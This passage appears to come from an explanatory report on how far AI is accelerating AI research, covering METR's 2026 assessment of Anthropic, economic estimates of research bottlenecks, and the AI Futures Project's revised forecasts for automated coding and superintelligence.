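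Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes, such as using only DeepMind's data, because they had the best wage data for it, or leaving out 2024, when AI may have begun to help with research. The frontier-experiments version always gave a σ close to or below zero. The baseline version usually gave a value between about 1.5 and 2.8, but gave 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. That estimate is below 1 while the usual range is above it, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1, in which case r would have to be multiplied by labour's share of research.

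The data on research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so they assumed that ratio for every company in every year. In the 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about nine times as much computing as final training, although the two sources may define research and training differently. If the true ratio never changed, getting it wrong only alters the equation's constant. But assuming a fixed ratio also means that K/T never varies, so the frontier-experiments version has no variation in the number of experiments to learn from. Training compute also appears on both sides of that equation, which helps explain why it fits 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline has better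 data but cannot account for experiments that must grow with the models, and they do not claim to know which version is right.

If the baseline is right, a sudden 900-fold rise in AI labour could greatly speed up research on the existing chips, and a software intelligence explosion would depend on whether r exceeds 1. If the frontier-experiments version is right, most of that labour would be idle until experiments finished. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, but a higher x could ease this bottleneck. AI researchers who could learn as much from runs a tenth of the size could do ten times as many useful experiments. If x kept rising as AI improved, the feedback could continue with no extra chips.

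### Testing the bottleneck directly

Purchasing records cannot show what a company would have discovered with a different mix of researchers and computing. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour as well, giving some teams twice the labour, others twice the computing, and others both. Doubling only the labour should achieve almost nothing if σ is near zero, but a good deal if σ is well above 1.

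To find out which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth, the researchers would also have to test the resulting ideas in training runs of several sizes. If the ideas that work best in small runs also work best in large ones, experiments don't have to grow with frontier models, which would favor the baseline version. A ranking that changes with run size would favor the frontier-experiments version. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

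Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human teams to cut the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their guesses may be poor, but they would address the question directly, whereas inferring the answer from wages and chip prices requires a chain of assumptions about how companies spend their money.

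### People's research as a guide to AI's

The biggest weakness in all these estimates is that they use data on human research to predict research done by AI. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Cunningham and colleagues combine human staff, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single measure of research effort, so that they can use historical data on people in place of data on AI. This works only if doubling research effort has the same effect whoever provides it.

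An early test gives some reason to doubt that computing can replace researchers. In July 2026 METR published a comparison of how well people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as evidence that returns diminish much faster for AI labour than for human labour.

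The agents' curve comes from a single run and shows the effect of giving one AI system a larger budget. In an intelligence explosion, each system would also have a more capable successor, which might find improvements that its predecessor could not. The result is therefore evidence mainly against the idea that more copies of the same system can replace more researchers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of gains in ability, which Davidson expects to drive most of the progress.

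The historical figures also come from a period when research input grew two- to fourfold a year, but Davidson and Houlden apply them to a workforce that grows 900-fold at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that the Jones equation has no hard limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden rise in effort can achieve, but its extra parameter is even harder to estimate.

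Newer data will not necessarily fix this, because AI systems now do part of the research and analysts have to count that work as an input alongside staff and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much the companies spend on running AI for research. Analysts who count only staff will miss the fastest-growing part of the effort, and their estimates of r will be too high.

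## What was measured inside AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence so far on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal records to estimate how much faster its models were improving and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, staff surveys and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its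 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, notes that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The team saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released. It could date these models by the day most employees gained access, which avoids the release delays that distort public charts. The team did not ask to try the models itself.

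Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the improvement had been as little as 1.3 times as fast or as much as 3 times as fast.

Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction affected a conclusion, but readers can examine only the benchmark part of the argument. Midway through, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing between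 capabilities and safety.

### The index behind the figure of 1.9

The benchmark evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. It relies on item response theory, which educational testers use to compare people who sat different exams. In the standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

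p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Fitting all the results together gives every model a value of C, even though few models have taken every test. To look for acceleration, analysts fit two connected straight lines to C over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

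In METR's main analysis, the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio also depends on the analyst's assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, because capability has no natural unit and those assumptions partly determine the distance between two very hard benchmarks. When METR varied its analysis choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

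Including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's true baseline pace, before October 2025, was 20% faster than the index shows, its ratio drops to about 1.6.

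Including unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the same pace before and after it. That reading is harder to defend when the internal models are included. The size of the acceleration surprised many forecasters, and several then moved their dates earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

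An acceleration this large need not come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index had already begun rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI contributed little to research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period begins around then, so Anthropic's doubling came on top of a pace that was already fast by historical standards. The earlier episode shows that a new training method can nearly double the slope, so the benchmark curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

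### Separating AI's contribution from computing and staff

METR's staff therefore looked at what else had changed. They were confident from compute records that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Staff growth is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and METR thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

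That 80% is a subjective estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. Applying it to the measured ratio implies that AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR's published reasoning deals with the computing used to train models and has little to say about experimental compute. Karthik Tadepalli made this objection three weeks after the assessment appeared. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from an equation of Greenblatt's for the rate of software progress:

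software progress ∝ L^0.55 K^0.45

L is research labour and K is experimental compute. Suppose AI makes researchers three times as productive. They then have three times as many ideas ready to test, which makes each unit of experimental compute more valuable. If the company can get more compute at a constant price, its best response is to triple K too. Software progress then triples, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experimental compute. The other 20% is due to neither.

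Anthropic's researchers provide some support for this. One said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said they were limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that the company can keep adding more.

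The assumption of a constant price is probably false, since extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips or be diverted from training and serving customers. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong for the original figure to hold. AI's share of the two inputs' combined effect reaches 80% only if each doubling of experimental compute makes the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive, or if Anthropic has made less than a third of the optimal adjustment. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that a leading company would be so slow to reallocate its scarcest resource.

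Part of this disagreement is about how much of the gain to credit to AI. The extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made the researchers more productive, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. The distinction between gains from labour and gains from extra computing matters more for the models in which AI replaces researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. A company in that position could still move computing from other uses into experiments, but once there was none left to move, only the labour part of the gain would continue to feed back.

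It also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of AI progress from before AI contributed much, provided the increase is plausibly due to automated research rather than computing or other inputs. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the company's central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks the company has since crossed the threshold for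 dramatic acceleration. Reasonable analyses put the speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so deciding whether it exceeds 2 requires judgment.

### Anthropic's ratings of its own work

Anthropic published its own account in September 2026. It divided its research and development into 378 task categories and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year.

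The 26% figure is useful because it estimates how work is divided between people and AI, which most forecasts have to assume. But the company made the estimate about itself, using the product whose progress it describes. A task that Claude leads under supervision still takes some human time, so 26% is not the share of research that could continue without people. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

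The ratings also suggest that AI helped mostly on tasks that people still led. If AI did 26% of research tasks instantly and for free, and people moved to the remaining tasks and did them without assistance, effective research labour would rise by a factor of only 2.1, using GATE's elasticity of 0.61. If labour uplift at Anthropic was larger than that, AI must also have been speeding people up on the remaining tasks.

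### More code, faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. In informal emoji polls that October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Measured progress had roughly doubled. These figures are compatible because writing code is one part of research and researchers are one input to progress.

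METR had already seen such measures diverge widely. In early 2025 it let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Among the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, the AI-assisted tasks contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code as the unassisted ones (95% interval). The slowdown is out of date, since those developers had much weaker models and less practice with them, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a reason to distrust polls. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) objected to its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

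METR's newest experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is better evidence than a poll, and it suggests that newer models add a good deal to what people can do. But the task was to improve a single number, which suits AI, and METR counted only human working time.

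Outside the AI companies, more code has not led to a similar increase in finished software. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what is worth building and check that it works. People are also encouraged to write things they would previously have left out, because code is easier to produce.

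Anthropic accepts the general point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argued that it reveals a fair amount about labour uplift. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI makes an hour of coding c times as productive, and that it does nothing for the rest of their work. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, labour uplift u and the rise in code output M are

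u = (½c^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

M = c^σ u^(1−σ)

Here σ measures how easily coding can replace other research work. Nobody knows c or σ, but M is 8, and that turns out to be nearly enough:

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

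When coding and other work complement each other, researchers spend the time they save on other work, so code output rises eightfold only with an enormous speed-up per hour. When code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, code output could never more than double, so Kwa's data are also evidence against that extreme case.

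A weak assumption in the estimate is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the middle of the range from the 2025 trial, the real increase is 4.4-fold and labour uplift is about 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines and that half of the remainder might have little value, which would reduce uplift to 1.6. Kwa also assumes that researchers allocate their time rationally, but some may be writing more code because it has become more fun. His central estimate of uplift was about 2.5 from coding agents alone, excluding any help with reading, planning or analysis.

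### How much labour uplift a doubling needs

Cotra works in the other direction, from overall progress, measured as growth in effective compute, back to labour. If growth in training compute has not changed, software has to supply all of the acceleration, so software progress must speed up by more than the total does. Labour in turn is only one input to software progress, and its uplift has to be larger again. With Greenblatt's exponent, and software supplying half of the original growth, the steps are

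software speed-up = u^0.55

overall speed-up = ½ + ½u^0.55

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Kwa, from code output in spring 2026 | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | Anthropic, for staff using Mythos Preview | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 6.5 | needed to produce METR's 1.9 | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 | staff polls in October 2026 | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

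Earlier in the year, Redwood Research had thought the fourfold figure very unlikely to be true. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the figure would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its current position and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This definition concerns faster researchers, who are worth more than extra researchers in Davidson and Houlden's equation.

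Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight and gets an uplift of roughly 4 to 9. She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The human staff grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at its new pace. She guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that after several months the uplift needed is about 10, and she finds it striking that the figure from the staff polls is 12.

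The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute grew no faster than before. If Anthropic instead increased it in proportion to labour uplift, as Tadepalli expects, an uplift of 2.8, Kwa's figure before he allowed for wordier code, would be enough to make software progress 2.8 times as fast. The same doubling of progress is therefore consistent with researchers being about three times or about ten times as productive, depending on how fast experimental compute grew, and Anthropic has not published that data.

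Suppose the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experimental compute is 0.61, as in the last section's bottleneck estimates, the two have equal weight, and experimental compute stayed on its earlier path. Making software progress 2.8 times as fast would then require a nearly 200-fold labour uplift, far more than staff have reported. Either the bottleneck is milder than this σ implies, or Anthropic has been running many more experiments, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

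### Objections from before and after the assessment

Some of the sceptics' arguments date from the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview was the only model under discussion. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether it had jumped ahead simply because it was bigger. Leaked information placed it in a new tier above the Opus models. If size explained the jump, later models might return to a slower pace. METR has answered much of this argument. It found that training compute had not been growing faster, and the newer internal models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

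Naam objected to the same jump for a different reason. He used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's public scale. Mythos Preview looked roughly on trend on the public scale, but on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in a little over two. Both results start from the same scores, so the dispute is about the conversion. Few benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, which makes any conversion uncertain and also makes it difficult to know whether Anthropic's index measures what other people would call progress. METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers shows that this problem remains.

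His criticism in September 2026 also predates METR's assessment, but METR's findings do not refute it, because they concern well-specified tasks and his comparison was with the untidy work of real organisations. Some of Anthropic's figures do count against his view. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, the result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. These figures are self-reported and unaudited. The code-speed result is also another example of a narrow measure being weak evidence of overall progress, since it rose about 17-fold and overall progress did not speed up by nearly that much.

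In the research loop, the untidy part of the work includes choosing which experiments to run. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite its limits, partly because METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Further acceleration is compatible with Naam's view as long as people make the choices and AI carries them out. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take will find more good ones, even if the ideas themselves are no better, provided the company has the computing power to test them.

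## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Research taste is forecasters' term for skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, it is the last part of AI research that people do better than AI, so the date of a take-off depends heavily on how soon AI acquires it. The group published one take-off model with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and a more detailed one that December, and repeatedly revised its forecast dates during 2026.

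When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, as they explained afterwards in a note. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and readers should perhaps treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

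### Years of human work divided by a rising speed-up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. This AI system does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies per human researcher on 5% of its computing. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, has the same speed and numbers but matches the best human researcher at the whole job, including research taste. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researcher is twice the gap between the best and the company's median researcher, measured on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

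For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long a fixed human staff would need to cross it without AI's help and without more computing. They then divided that time by the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The factor grows as the systems improve, so the division has to proceed in small steps. If people alone would need T years, and the speed-up is m(x) once a fraction x of the work is done, the gap takes

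∫ T / m(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage for each equal piece of work, from m₀ to m₁, this comes to

T × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀).

The published figures for the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher are four years of human work and a speed-up that rises from 5 to 25. These give a gap of 4 × 0.16 / 1.61 = 0.40 years, or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have the missing skills, leaving no gap. Including that chance lowers the median for human work to about 3.4 years and the gap to about four months, in line with their published date of July 2027. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of six and a half months.

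The four-year estimate combines several guesses about what a superhuman coder would lack. People might need two years if they only had to build new training environments, and five if those environments needed much more computing or if the missing ability posed a scientific problem, such as learning from little data.

The initial speed-up of 5 is also a judgement, and a fairly restrained one. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but research speeds up far less because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. During this first gap, elite human scientists direct large teams of AI coders. The forecast includes no human contribution after that.

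The same formula gives these times for all three gaps:

| Gap | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

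On these central values, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The amount of human work required grows about fivefold from each gap to the next, and the gaps get shorter only because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the speed-up to grow faster than that. Nobody has measured a speed-up close to 250-fold. Their 80% range for the last gap runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. Their simulation, which allows for such ranges, puts superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

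### How coding, taste and experiments combine

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the separate forecasts of timelines and take-off with a single simulation. In outline, it treats research as

research effort = number of experiments × value of each experiment.

Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Automated coding therefore helps a lot at first, but less and less as the company runs short of compute for its experiments. Better taste does not have this limit, because a well-chosen experiment can use no more compute than a poor one. Eli Lifland currently estimates that an experiment chosen by a leading company's best researcher is worth about four times one chosen by its median researcher.

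The first of the simulation's three stages extends METR's time-horizon trend to the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Lifland and Kokotajlo both assume that the time horizon grows superexponentially with effective compute.

The second stage lasts until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the Automated Coder's taste is at the start of the stage, and how quickly taste improves from there. Until then, people still supply the judgement about how to use the extra coding.

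In the third stage, AI does all the research, and better taste speeds up progress, which improves taste again. The AI Futures Project calls the strongest form of this a taste-only singularity, in which improving taste, with no extra coding or chips, makes each doubling of AI's speed-up take less time than the last. This happens if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is the same comparison as between λ and β in the Jones equation.

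In the median case of the December model, improvements in AI research taste don't outpace diminishing returns to research, so each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In the April forecast, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before. If taste takes the place of AI labour in the Jones equation, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so the change amounts to lowering r from about 2 to about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 lies in between. The estimate of 0.8 comes mainly from data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range of ability on various measures.

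The uncertainty is large enough that in 38% of the simulations each doubling still takes less time than the last, and 17% accelerate at least as sharply as the April forecast. Unlike the April model, the December model also lets the supply of computing grow, so progress can continue at a good pace even when taste alone would not sustain it. Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, largely because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy.

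### Why coding automation moved to the early 2030s

With Lifland's median inputs, the old method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon doublings shortened and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model gives December 2031, between three and five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
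| Slower growth in computing and research staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute counted as an input | 1 year |
| New estimates, mainly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The largest change corrects a conceptual mistake. In the old model, the forecasters assumed that if AI made software research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help lasted. They had not noticed that this left out diminishing returns. Partly because of a bug, they also assumed that AI's help would grow quickly on the way to full automation.

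New evidence accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years, because 80% time horizons grew more slowly than Lifland had expected. The rest came from changes to the model and its inputs, most of which could have been made in April. These changes are a reason to trust the December version more than the previous one, but they also show that a simulation with many inputs can contain a multi-year error without looking wrong.

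Lifland added time for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data, which moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2032. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. His intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away conflicted with the model, but he mostly went with the model. If each doubling of the time horizon took equally long and his other inputs were unchanged, the model would have given 2034.

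### Earlier dates in 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. The result depends on which measure is used. By Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures, the scenario's 80% time horizons are more than 110 times too long.

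By April, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had made a change of similar size. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the changes partly to METR's revised task suite and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months, and he could not have checked that requirement against any benchmark.

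Since the required horizon was so hard to choose, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other routes to the Automated Coder in August. One extends the relation between AI capability and the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If the uplift is u and the excess u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait until it reaches u* is

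d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That is a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested an uplift of 4 and, after a correction for one unusually strong model, a doubling time of 3.5 months. Those values would bring the date forward by about a year. An uplift of 1.04, roughly the lowest Kokotajlo considered plausible, would push it back to about 2030. This forecast is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but it depends on uplift, which people report very unreliably.

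*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made the model simulate training runs, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a system's abilities until the company trains a new one. This slowed the take-off somewhat. An evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to raise by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. Overall, the dates changed little, and the authors felt more confident because the three routes agreed.

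Their medians up to that point had moved later and then earlier again:

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (for Kokotajlo, the intelligence explosion) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

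An Automated Coder is a somewhat less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder. In August, Brendan Halstead's median forecast for the Automated Coder was January 2029. All three forecasters had very wide ranges, and Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

Twelve weeks after the August update, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts far more than any earlier evidence had. In its benchmark analysis, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under the formula with Greenblatt's exponent, this speed-up would require a labour uplift of nearly 5. The August model had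 given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group.

The forecasters also reran an approximation of the original AI 2027 scenario. In that run, AI's contribution to research reached 1.7 in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, so actual progress on this measure appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. In August the same group had judged that overall progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both judgements can hold because the August comparison also covered benchmarks, revenue, computing and other measures.

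All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to do all white-collar work, which they define as outperforming top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

### Simple extrapolations and the filtered model

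Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at the recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty |
| Research speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027, depending on the starting figures |
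| Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its own research | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

A toy model by Tom Davidson also points to some time in 2027, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens.

Most of the simple methods only extend a recent trend. The extrapolation of taste, for example, starts from the faster pace METR found but doesn't account for further automation raising that pace. The extrapolation of labour uplift assumes exponential growth, which the authors think may be too slow, and starts from staff reports that may overstate the uplift.

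For the filtered model, the forecasters keep the original ranges for every input, simulate many histories, and discard those that do not match METR's estimate. In the median remaining history, AI's taste had already reached a median researcher's level by September 2026. That leaves less of the gap to the best researcher, and further automation speeds up progress across it. The filtered date therefore comes at least five months before the date from simply extrapolating taste.

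Filtering also selects histories that were accelerating sharply. If a model assigns a low probability to a speed-up of 1.7, the histories that reach it usually do so through a steep late climb, and histories that climb steeply in the autumn of 2026 tend to keep climbing. The forecasters got later dates when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 means AI's extra contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If the speed-up had been 1.1 in May, that contribution would have had to double about every two months. A higher figure for May therefore implies slower growth since then, even though AI was contributing more in May.

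The February date is less reliable than the rest. If the August model was wrong about the relation between capability and speed-up, then the few histories that pass the filter match November for the wrong reasons, and their forecasts for 2027 are unreliable. There is also little evidence on taste itself. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on P-Zero's tasks, but those tasks have verifiable answers.

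### What went wrong in August

Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by systems that fall just short of an Automated Coder. They also infer that each point of capability has recently increased AI's speed-up by a larger factor than before. That would make sense if few coding tasks already needed a person, because the ceiling on labour rises steeply as the automated share approaches 100%.

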